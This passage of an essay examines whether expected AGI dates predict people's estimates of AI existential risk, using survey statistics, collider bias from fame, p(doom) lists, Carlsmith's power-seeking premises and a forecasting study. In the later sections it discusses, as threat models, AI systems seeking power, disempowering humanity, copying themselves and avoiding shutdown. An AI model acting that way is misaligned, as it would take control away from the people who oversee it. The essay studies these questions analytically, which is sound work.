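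The definition of AGI can also change the label. Portfolio reports that the researchers' median date for automating every occupation was 2098 in the same round. A person who expects machines both to automate every occupation and to be better at every task in 2060 would therefore have an early timeline for the occupations and a late one for the tasks.

Judging one group by another group's medians can even make the exceptions disappear. The 59 people who work on existential risk gave AGI dates from 2027 to 2045 and risk estimates from 5% to 95%. By the 2023 researchers' medians, all 59 have early timelines and none has a risk estimate below the median, so none is an exception. By the group's own medians, the formula predicts about 25 exceptions.

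### Skewed answers and round numbers

Real risk estimates don't follow a bell curve. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) compared the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 researchers from the 2023 survey. The researchers' mean was 16.2%, more than three times their median, because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 0% to 70%. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would put about a quarter of the estimates below 0%.

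Skew alone does not change who is an exception. If everybody with a high estimate doubled it, they would all stay on the same side of the median. A statistical measure called Blomqvist's beta has the same property. *Estimators for Archimedean copulas in high dimensions* (2012) defines it as the share of cases on matching sides of the two medians minus the share on opposite sides. Here, that is the share of people who fit the link minus the share of exceptions. The actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) calculates it for insurance claim size and coverage amount, and gets 0.3, equivalent to 35% exceptions, whether it uses the coverage in dollars or its logarithm.

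But people usually report the ordinary correlation, which does change when the answers are skewed. Suppose timelines follow a bell curve and the logarithms of risk estimates do too, with the same ratio of mean to median risk estimate as in the 2023 researcher survey. A reported correlation of 0.25 would then correspond to a ρ of about 0.5 in the formula, and the share of exceptions would be 33% instead of 42%. The existential-risk group's answers were less skewed, with a mean of 34% and a median of 25%, so the same correction would only reduce the expected number of exceptions from 25 to 24.

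A few extreme people can shift the count in the other direction, above what the formula predicts. Suppose 90 people in a group of 100 show no link, while the other 10 are three standard deviations out on both measures, with early timelines and high risk estimates. The correlation for the whole group would be about 0.47, for which the formula predicts 34 exceptions. The actual number would be about 44, because the correlation comes entirely from those 10 people.

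The formula also holds for some distributions other than the normal. *Comparison of correlation-based measures of concordance in terms of asymptotic variance* (2020) gives the same arcsine relation for every "elliptical" pattern of dependence, including some with far more extreme cases than the normal. The corner counts are less robust because they depend on the pattern among people far from the middle.

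The quartiles that Hanania gives are all round numbers that people often choose when guessing, so many respondents may have given exactly the median. The formula assumes that nobody did. If 8 of 59 people answered exactly 25%, counting them as high instead of low could change the number of exceptions by as many as eight. That is more than the difference in exceptions between a correlation of 0.25 and no correlation.

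### What one exception is worth as evidence

Suppose we pick someone at random from a group and she turns out to be an exception. How much should that lower our confidence in the link? We can answer with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what we saw if one claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. For a correlation of 0.25 against no link, the ratio is

0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84

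We multiply our earlier odds by this ratio. If we thought the two claims equally likely, at odds of 1 to 1, our odds should now be 0.84 to 1, so our confidence in the link falls from 50% to about 46%. If the person had fitted the link, the ratio would have been 0.58 / 0.50 = 1.16, and our confidence would have risen to about 54%.

A second random exception would lower the probability of a link to 41%. Reaching odds of nearly 10 to 1 against the link would take 13 exceptions in a row, which would happen only about once in 8,000 tries even if there were no link. A real sample would contain both exceptions and people who fit the link, and their effects would mostly cancel out. One of each multiplies the odds of a link by 0.97.

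The last column of the next table shows the size of random sample typically needed to reach odds of 10 to 1 against a claimed link if there is no link.

| Claimed correlation | Likelihood ratio from one exception | Likelihood ratio from one person who fits | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.06 | about 1,130 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.16 | about 176 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | about 39 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.54 | about 13 |
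| 0.9 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 6 or 7 |

These samples are so large partly because sorting people into early or late timelines and high or low risk estimates discards most of what they said. If we recorded the year and percentage each person gave, and the bell-curve assumption held, about 70 people would be enough to test a claimed correlation of 0.25.

A claim of 0.9 is much easier to damage, since it allows only 14 exceptions per 100 people. Two random exceptions already give odds of about 12 to 1 against it. One person from the early and unworried corner would do far more. At a correlation of 0.9 fewer than one person in 10,000 is there, compared with 625 in 10,000 if there is no link, so finding one would count against the claim by hundreds to one. (That figure depends on the thin edges of the bell curve, where the assumption is least trustworthy.)

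Exceptions can be strong evidence against a strong link but only weak evidence that there is no link. If two people picked at random are both exceptions, that favours a correlation of 0.25 over one of 0.9 by more than 8 to 1, but it favours no correlation over one of 0.25 by only about 1.4 to 1. If Kurzweil had been picked at random, and his risk estimate really was below the group's median, someone who believed in a correlation of 0.9 should have switched to a much lower one, but would have had little reason to switch to zero.

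## How fame selects the examples

People cite Kurzweil because he was already famous, partly for his early AI timeline and his optimism. Most people cited in this debate became known through a company, a campaign, a prize or an interview. If these routes favour some combinations of timeline and risk estimate, the famous examples can suggest a link that doesn't exist in the field, or hide one that does.

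### How people become known

Founding an AI company mostly attracts people with early timelines. Few people would spend years and billions of other people's money on AGI if they expected it in 2090, and Sarma and colleagues noted that some heads of leading laboratories expect it within a few years. Founders' risk estimates vary much more. Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, gave 50% in December 2024. Amodei gave 25%, while Benjamin Mann, who co-founded Anthropic with him, gave a range of 0% to 10%. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that the risk is above zero. Founders therefore provide examples of early timelines with both high and low risk estimates, but few examples of late timelines. Well-known AI funders also disagree about risk. The investor Marc Andreessen puts it at 0%, and Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, puts it at about 10% to 30%.

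People who lead campaigns against AI development tend to give high risk estimates, almost by definition. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80% in December 2023, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave more than 90% in April 2025. There is less reason to expect campaign leaders to have short timelines. A demand to stop now sounds more reasonable if AGI is near, so they probably tend to combine short timelines with high risk estimates, but a campaigner doesn't need to name a year.

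Prizes are probably a more neutral way to choose examples, because committees award them for past research. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, and their risk estimates range from under 0.01% for LeCun to about 20% for Bengio. But journalists still choose which prizewinner to call, and one who resigns to warn the public makes a better story. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) recount that Hinton left Google over his fears in May 2023, the same month he signed a widely reported statement on extinction risk.

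People with dramatic opinions are more likely to say something quotable. LeCun's comparison with an asteroid and Yampolskiy's 99.9% are both easy to repeat. People who think AI will change little for a long time are harder to quote. Fisher and Severini observe that public debate routinely skips the question of whether AGI will transform society at all, because arguments about existential risk attract more attention. That would help explain why the view that AGI is too far off to worry about has no famous proponent, although it was common in Field's survey.

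Finally, a person's risk estimate can become well known only if someone asks for a number and the person gives one. *p(doom) ranges from 10 to 99 depending on who you ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a tool its writer built to search 392 podcast episodes for such figures. One result was an estimate of 90% to 99% from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Several of the podcasts are about AI safety, so their hosts mostly interview people who already take the risk seriously. People who say only that the risk isn't zero, as Lila Ibrahim did, give no number to quote. This selection seems to favour high estimates, but there is little evidence about which timelines it favours.

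These routes to fame suggest that either an early timeline or a high risk estimate can help make a person known, and that people with neither mostly stay unknown. The evidence is thin because it covers only a few dozen famous people, with no count of those who stayed unknown.

### Selection on a common effect

Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two tossed coins lands heads. The coins don't affect each other, but anyone who hears the bell and sees tails on one coin knows that the other is heads. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain a problem in medical research. Statisticians call the bell a collider because both coins affect it. If we look only at the tosses that rang the bell, the coins become negatively correlated.

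*Endogenous Selection Bias* (Elwert and Winship, 2014) has a similar example about Hollywood, which the course notes *Covariates* set out step by step. If talent and beauty are unrelated, and either can make someone a successful actor, then a successful actor without talent must be beautiful, so the two are negatively linked among successful actors. In the medical version, Berkson's paradox, a study of hospital patients can find a negative link between two risk factors that are unrelated in the general population, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*.

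Fame could work like the hospital in this example. If either predicting an early date or giving a high risk estimate can make someone well known, a well-known person who isn't worried probably predicts an early date. We would then expect to hear about people like Kurzweil, however timelines and risk estimates are linked across the whole field.

Munafò and colleagues also found a link of this kind in real data, from a study that followed mothers and children in south-west England. Among about 7,000 mothers, a genetic score for smoking was unrelated to having a degree. They then looked at 791 mothers from a subgroup whose families had given DNA samples at several points over the years. Mothers with degrees were more likely to be in this subgroup, and smokers were less likely. Within it, each additional standard deviation on the smoking score was associated with 20% higher odds of having a degree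 (margin of error 2% to 41%).

### How visibility changes the link

The size of the distortion follows an exact rule, which is easiest to see with numbers. Take 1,000 people, of whom 290 are early-high, 210 early-low, 210 late-high and 290 late-low. These are the numbers that the previous section's formula gives for a correlation of 0.25. The odds of a high risk estimate are 290 to 210 among early people and 210 to 290 among late people, and dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

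(290 / 210) / (210 / 290) = 1.9

An odds ratio of 1 means no link, and anything below 1 means that the link is reversed.

Now let v1, v2, v3 and v4 be the shares of early-high, early-low, late-high and late-low people who become visible. Multiplying each group by its own share gives

odds ratio among visible people = population odds ratio × (v1 × v4) / (v2 × v3)

*Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version, in which selection multiplies the odds ratio by exp(δ₃). Here δ₃ measures how much one trait's effect on the logarithm of a person's chance of selection depends on the other trait. With two yes-or-no traits, exp(δ₃) is the fraction in the formula above.

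If 5% of the people who fit the link become visible and 10% of the exceptions do, we see 29 people who fit and 42 exceptions. The odds ratio falls from 1.9 in the whole population to 0.48 among the visible people, which reverses the link. If the rates are swapped, we see 58 people who fit and 21 exceptions, and the odds ratio rises to 7.6. The table adds two other patterns, and every row uses the same population.

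| What makes people visible | v1, v2, v3, v4 | Odds ratio among visible people | Exceptions per 100 visible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to do with their opinions | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 1.9 | 42 |
| Being an exception | 5%, 10%, 10%, 5% | 0.48 | 59 |
| Fitting the link | 10%, 5%, 5%, 10% | 7.6 | 27 |
| Being early or worried, with no bonus for both | 10%, 10%, 10%, 1% | 0.19 | 57 |
| Being early (4 times as visible) and, separately, being worried (3 times) | 24%, 8%, 6%, 2% | 1.9 | 28 |

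Small differences in visibility can hide a link of this size. If exceptions are 1.4 times as visible as people who fit the pattern, the odds ratio among visible people is about 1.

In the last row, the most visible people are 12 times as visible as the least visible, but the odds ratio doesn't change. An early timeline multiplies a person's visibility by four whatever their risk estimate, and a high risk estimate multiplies it by three whatever their timeline, so the factors cancel in the odds ratio. Anyone who objects that fame distorts the link therefore has to explain why particular combinations of timeline and risk estimate get more or less attention than multiplying the two effects would give. It isn't enough that famous people tend to have early timelines or tend to be alarmed.

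Other measures of the link do change in that row. Exceptions fall from 42 per 100 people to 28, because the visible group contains so many early-high people. In the population, early people are 1.4 times as likely as late people to give a high risk estimate (58% against 42%), but among visible people they are only 1.2 times as likely (81% against 68%). Gkatzionis and colleagues show that this ratio of probabilities can shift even when the odds ratio stays the same. Someone who counts exceptions among famous people can therefore misjudge the link in the population even when the odds ratio is right.

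The routes to fame described above look most like the row in which being early or worried is enough, where the visible people show a reversed link. But a preference for strong opinions could have the opposite effect. Suppose that people become known only if they are in the top or bottom quarter of the group on both timeline and risk. By the previous section's figures, about 89 people in 1,000 are in each of the two corners that fit the link and about 39 in each of the other two. The odds ratio among known people would then be about 5.2, which would make the link look much stronger than it is. With so little evidence about the four rates, it is hard to tell even which way fame distorts the link.

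The person making the argument then chooses which famous people to cite. A writer who cites half of the famous exceptions and a tenth of the famous people who fit the pattern divides the odds ratio by a further 25.

### Fame and forecasting

The best evidence on famous forecasters comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts, on their own subjects and on subjects they knew little about, and checked them against what happened. According to an account from Marquette Law School, fame was the only consistent predictor of how well an expert did, and the more famous experts did worse.

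*Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's New Yorker review of the book, quotes Tetlock's narrower claim that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight". Overconfident people state probabilities that are too extreme, but they may still be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock gave the example of the 2016 election, when the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning and the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%.

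This is partly explained by how journalists find experts. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants media attention shouldn't be diffident, and according to Marquette Law School, people who book television guests tend to call experts with strong, coherent views. Tetlock calls experts who explain most things with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas foxes. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he said hedgehogs have made more than their share of the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions of the last 50 years, but foxes are right more often.

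One famous success is weak evidence of skill. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can even be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so a careful forecaster seldom predicts one. People who overreact to signals predict them more often, and so make more of the correct predictions, according to NYU Stern's summary, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. The argument starts from a formal model, and *Predicting the Next Big Thing* reports results consistent with it from two laboratory experiments and from professional forecasts in the Wall Street Journal.

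Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI or catastrophe in the same way, so applying these findings to AI takes some guesswork. They suggest that famous people's dates are too precise and their risk estimates too close to 0% or 100%, but not that one kind of exception is more likely than the other to become famous. The argument about bold predictions does suggest a bias towards early timelines. Someone who said years ago that AI would soon write working software has already won credit for it, while someone who expects AGI in 2080 can't be proved right for another half-century. By the table's logic, a bias towards early timelines alone would leave the odds ratio unchanged.

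### Public lists of risk estimates

People looking for named examples often start from a list such as PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, and the page ends by inviting readers to join. The list includes 22 named people, among them PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, as well as four surveyed groups and some comparisons, such as BASE jumping every week for a year.

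The entries are sorted from highest risk to lowest, and 17 of the 22 people are above "Russian Roulette (1 trigger pull)", a risk of one in six. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median was 10%, so fewer than half gave a figure as high as one in six. Worried people therefore make up a much larger share of the list than of the field. The list gives no AGI dates, so anyone who uses it to argue about the link between timelines and risk has to find the dates elsewhere.

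Some people are on such lists because they answered a question in an interview, and others because they volunteered an estimate. In March 2024, Yampolskiy posted on X that he was at 99.999999%, with a link to PauseAI's list. Pause IA, the French branch, calls its version *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* ("p(doom) ranking of scientists"), but it includes Meindertsma and the blogger Scott Alexander.

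Many entries are old. PauseAI still describes Lina Khan as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, which she left in January 2025, and LeCun as working at Meta. Its figure for AI safety researchers is the mean of 44 answers from 2021. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, appears elsewhere with an estimate of about 5% to 50%, dated May 2025. He gave that estimate in May 2011, and the 2025 date is when somebody looked it up. An entry like this can create a false exception, because a reader may pair an old risk estimate with a much newer timeline.

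Numbers can also change as people copy them. In August 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed what would happen if transformative AI arrived very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that case below 10% or above 90%. Grey and Segerie, who credit PauseAI's list among their sources, give his estimate as 50%. That is the midpoint of the range, but it leaves out his assumption that transformative AI arrives very soon. Someone who expects it to arrive late could accept the same conditional estimate and still give a much lower total risk.

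AI Impacts' list avoids some of these problems by giving each estimate's year, source and exact outcome. It has two entries for Toby Ord from 2020. One is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. The other is a 20% chance that humanity doesn't survive in control of its future, *if* something more intelligent than us appears this century. A list with only one number per person would put Ord at the researchers' latest median if it used the first estimate, and above it if it used the second.

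### When famous people are the right ones to ask

Famous people may deserve extra attention because they know more. Amodei can see systems that his company hasn't released, and Hinton helped to invent the methods behind them. This is a good reason to give their estimates more weight when asking how soon AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. But it doesn't make them a fair sample for asking how often early timelines go with high risk estimates.

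Technical knowledge may help less than one would expect, even in judging the danger itself. Fisher and Severini argue that nobody can infer much about a hypothetical AGI from a detailed understanding of today's systems, and that predictions about it depend heavily on beliefs about history and technological change. They cite Hinton's view that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in disposition and mood. He has attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

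Famous people also have more influence. Less than two weeks after the May 2023 statement on extinction, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the statement. Fisher and Severini point out that he treated the signatories' view as that of experts in general, although experts were deeply divided. For predicting what governments will do, the views of the people they listen to matter more than the average view.

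Influence could even produce a link between timelines and risk estimates. If readers take both from the same famous person, that pair of views will spread through the field even if no one's timeline affected their risk estimate.

Sometimes a claim is only about famous people. For example, the claim might be that, among the heads of the six largest AI companies, those who expect AGI soonest are the most worried. The right way to test this is to look up all six. Fame then doesn't affect who is included, but six people are too few to reveal much about causes.

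### Checking a list of names

A reader who meets an argument built on a list of names can check several things:

- Does each person have a timeline and a risk estimate in their own words, from about the same date? Names that lack either can't count for or against the link. This check removes LeCun and Yampolskiy, and arguably Kurzweil.
- Could someone else follow the compiler's rule and get the same names? "Everyone who has won the Turing Award since 2010" passes, and "leading voices in AI" doesn't.
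- How did each person become known? If all the short-timeline optimists run AI companies and all the pessimists run campaigns, it is better to compare founders with other founders.
- Is one of the four combinations missing? A list without any late-low people may show a reversed link for that reason alone.

The last check is to work out how much selection it would take to produce the list. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* recommends trying several possible patterns of selection, because the true one is usually unknown. Suppose a list has 6 people with early timelines and high risk estimates, 3 with early timelines and low estimates, 3 with late timelines and high estimates, and 6 with late timelines and low estimates. The odds ratio is 4. If people who fit the link were twice as likely as exceptions to get onto the list, the odds ratio in the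 population would be 1, meaning no link. If exceptions were twice as likely to get on, the population odds ratio would be 16.

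## Comparing the premises behind two people's numbers

If someone passes those checks and does expect AGI early but gives a low risk estimate, some other belief must be keeping the estimate low. To find it, we can compare the beliefs behind their estimate, one at a time, with those of someone whose estimate is much higher.

It helps to compare definitions first, because people who seem to disagree may have answered different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One side certainly has a star on it, and three others may have one. We could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident we are that a star *will* come up, and 4/6 if asked whether one *could*.

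The definition of AI matters just as much for timelines. A panel of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) gave an 80% chance that "APS" systems would be feasible to build by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. APS systems are AIs that beat the best humans at powerful tasks such as hacking or scientific research, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power. Joe Carlsmith, an Open Philanthropy analyst whose argument the panel was reviewing, reported both figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). He noted that they are compatible, since the definitions differ, but left open whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

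The two numbers also have to be for the same outcome and deadline. In a 2023 study described below, the Forecasting Research Institute counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output under $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under permanent AI rule would not qualify, although it would count as disempowerment in many surveys.

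Even when two people are answering the same question, one who expects advanced AI soon may still give a low risk estimate because of other beliefs. That person may think alignment is easy, or expect a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual move from human-level AI to something far beyond it, which would leave time to notice and fix problems. They may trust governments and companies to respond well. They may also doubt that AI would develop goals that conflict with human survival, or that it would have the means to kill or overpower everyone.

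### Swapping two people's timelines

In an invented example, two people agree on all the definitions and are both certain that AGI will arrive. The optimist expects it in 2030 and puts the risk at 2% if it arrives then and 1% if it arrives in 2060. The pessimist expects it in 2060 and puts the risk at 50% if it arrives then and 70% if it arrives in 2030. Both think an earlier arrival is more dangerous, yet the optimist, who expects AGI sooner, has a much lower risk estimate.

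The next table assigns them premises that would produce these numbers. Each probability assumes that the premises above it have come true, so multiplying down a column gives the risk.

| | Optimist, if 2030 (his date) | Optimist, if 2060 | Pessimist, if 2030 | Pessimist, if 2060 (her date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI develops goals that conflict with human survival | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| It has the means to act on them | 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
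| Society fails to stop it | 20% | 10% | 82% | 58% |
| **Risk** | **2%** | **1%** | **70%** | **50%** |

Their estimates are 48 points apart. If they swapped timelines and kept everything else, his estimate would fall to 1% and hers would rise to 70%, a gap of 69 points. The gap would be 68 points if they both used 2030 and 49 if they both used 2060. Each change widens the gap because their different dates were already making their estimates more similar.

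Changing the optimist's other premises would change his risk estimate much more. If he kept his 2030 date but adopted the pessimist's view of AI's goals, his estimate would rise from 2% to 9%. If he adopted only her view of how society would respond to AGI in 2030, it would rise to about 8%.

Swapping timelines would close some of the gap between two people who fit the usual link between shorter timelines and higher risk estimates. Suppose the pessimist expected AGI in 2030 and put the risk at 70%, while the optimist expected it in 2060 and put the risk at 1%. Their estimates would be 69 points apart before the swap and 48 points apart after it. Timelines would therefore account for 21 points, or about 30% of the original gap, and their other premises would account for the rest.

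Timelines matter to both people. An earlier date doubles the optimist's risk and moves the pessimist's odds of catastrophe from 1:1 to 7:3. In both cases the odds slightly more than double, so the timeline-driven account is true of both. But at either date the pessimist's odds are about a hundred times the optimist's, and a thirty-year difference in arrival changes the odds far too little to offset that.

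### Carlsmith's six premises

Real forecasters seldom publish their premises in a form that allows this kind of comparison. The best exception is a set of reviews of Carlsmith's 2021 report. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* explains that he divided the path to an AI catastrophe into steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get a risk of about 5% by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

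Each of his six premises assumes that the previous ones are true:

- **Timelines:** by 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems.
- **Incentives:** people have strong reasons to build and use them.
- **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
- **High-impact failures:** some of these systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage.
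- **Disempowerment:** the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- **Catastrophe:** that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their comments, and most of them gave a probability for every premise. The table compares Carlsmith's probabilities with those of four of these reviewers and with the medians of the superforecaster panel. David Wallace is a philosopher, and the engineer is an anonymous reviewer who worked on an AI research team.

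| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
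| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |

The superforecasters thought APS systems were more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did, and they expected stronger incentives and a harder alignment problem, yet their overall risk estimate was a fifth of his. Replacing his answers to the first three premises with theirs would double his estimate, while replacing his answers to the last three would divide it by about 49. The biggest difference is on disempowerment, where they gave 5% and he gave 40%. They expected people to stop misaligned AI before it took over.

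Part of the difference may be about values. The final premise is that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith thought was largely a question of philosophy and ethics. The superforecasters gave that premise a 40% probability. Replacing that number with Carlsmith's, with their other answers unchanged, would more than double their risk estimate.

Wallace and the engineer both reached an overall estimate of 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070, but his other answers imply a 17% chance of disempowerment if they did arrive. The engineer thought they were very likely by then, but expected people to correct most failures before they did much damage. If the two swapped timelines, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 15% and the engineer's would fall to about 0.3%. Someone who saw only the overall estimates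 would miss this disagreement. They would also miss that Wallace is closer to a long-timeline pessimist than his 2% suggests, because the 2070 deadline excludes most of the futures he might worry about.

Timelines also matter a great deal in the comparison between Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner. Multiplying Kokotajlo's six answers gives 44%, and multiplying Aschenbrenner's gives about 0.5%. If they swapped timelines, the figures would be about 14% and 1.6%, so the gap would shrink from 43 points to 12.5. The result is very different for the invented pair, who were both certain that AGI would come. When there is a deadline and real doubt about whether AI will arrive before it, the probability that it does multiplies all the other answers.

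Even here, the importance of timelines depends on whether we measure the gap in percentage points or as a ratio. Swapping their timelines closes about 70% of the gap in points. But Kokotajlo's risk estimate is 84 times Aschenbrenner's, and timelines account for a factor of only 3. The other premises account for the remaining factor of about 27, mainly because Kokotajlo thought that once AI had started causing serious damage, disempowerment was almost five times as likely as Aschenbrenner thought.

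Everyone in the table would give a higher overall estimate if they raised their first probability, the one for timelines, and kept the others. Yet timelines don't predict the overall estimates across the twelve reviewers. If we split the group at its median probability for timelines (70%) and its median overall estimate (just under 3%), three reviewers fall into each of the four combinations, so half of them are exceptions, as we would expect if there were no link. Twelve people chosen by Open Philanthropy can't tell us much about the field, and a correlation of 0.25 would predict five exceptions instead of six. But the reviews are a real example of a group in which everyone uses timelines to calculate risk, and timelines still don't distinguish people with high estimates from people with low ones.

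### The reasons behind one low estimate

We can tell from two people's numbers which premises they disagree about, but we need their arguments to understand why. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described himself as less steeped in the AI debate and explained his 0.5% at length. He thought a dangerous APS system would appear in a world full of other capable AIs, competing governments and automated cyber defences, which would stop it if it caused trouble. He compared it with China, which he called a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, but which other countries keep in check. Governments could also cut off a rogue system's supply of computer chips or bomb its data centres.

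He thought an AI takeover would require either a sudden jump in one system's abilities or a great many AIs deceiving people in the same way for years. He considered both implausible, but said that technical research on how likely they are could substantially change his estimate.

Carlsmith answered that AIs could keep one another in check and still leave humans with no power, just as competition among humans hasn't helped chimpanzees. He also thought many AIs could be misaligned for the same reason, that nobody had worked out how to align them. He doubted that people could safely use one misaligned AI to fight another, because helping it win would mean giving it more resources and freedom.

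Very little of this exchange depends on when AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner could have moved his timeline forward by twenty years and still expected competition to contain a rogue AI. To find out why someone like him wasn't worried, it would help more to ask how well competing AIs and governments would protect ordinary people than to ask again when AGI would arrive.

### Sceptics and worried experts in one study

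In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such premises by having people who disagreed about AI risk work together. The project followed up on a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months without much changing each other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

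*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account of the 2023 project, and the team published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025. The project had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

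The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. Small changes of mind are also common in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with intellectual opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

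The results on timelines point in two directions:

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups gave it almost the same chance of arriving by 2100, although the worried group's risk estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. If a timeline means the date of AI that can do most mental work, this counts against the timeline-driven account. (It isn't decisive, because the same 90% by 2100 could describe someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 or someone who expects it in 2085, and the later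 date would leave much less time for a catastrophe before the deadline.)

The account fits the evidence much better if a timeline means the date when AI replaces humans as the main force in the world. The groups estimated when AI's power over people would match or exceed the power that people held over other species in 2023. Their medians were 405 years apart, and the group with the earlier date was far more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues also list, among the main causes of disagreement, how long AI will take to far exceed human abilities in every relevant field.

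We can estimate how much of the risk gap that difference might explain. Suppose that a catastrophe requires AI to displace humans first, and that a worried participant gives displacement by 2100 an 80% chance while a sceptic gives it 10%. The worried participant must then put the risk after displacement at 25% to reach 20% overall, while the sceptic must put it at only 1.2% to reach 0.12%. Timelines account for a factor of 8 in the gap, and other beliefs about the danger account for a factor of about 21. Timelines would explain the whole gap only if the sceptic gave displacement by 2100 about a 0.5% chance, which a median date of 2450 allows but doesn't imply.

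Even if the date of displacement did explain the whole gap, it isn't purely a timeline. Someone who thinks people will keep AI under control will naturally put displacement centuries away, even if they expect very capable AI soon. Their late date would be a result of their optimism about control, not a cause of it. Displacement differs from catastrophe, since some participants might welcome it, but the two are close enough that citing displacement dates as proof that timelines drive risk estimates would partly assume the conclusion. In its own summary, the Forecasting Research Institute listed the sceptics' long gap between powerful AI and AI dominance as still needing explanation.

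Some of the groups' disagreement is clearly about timing, as the sceptics spread their probability over the whole thousand years and the worried group put most of theirs before 2100. But their similar answers for the full period don't show that they agree about the danger and disagree only about when it will come, because the question also included milder outcomes, such as AI halving the population or making people's lives very unhappy. The estimates may have moved closer because of the longer deadline, the wider set of outcomes, or both.

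### The best question to settle by 2030

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their risk estimates. Most would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years of progress without one would reassure the worried group.

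Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the answer would reduce the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 points to 21.48. The reduction is small partly because a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would give after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For example, a worried person who starts at 25% might fall to 6.2% after one answer, but if they think that answer has a 20% chance, they would rise only to 29.7% after the other. The Institute also pointed out that if a single question could be expected to settle most of the disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

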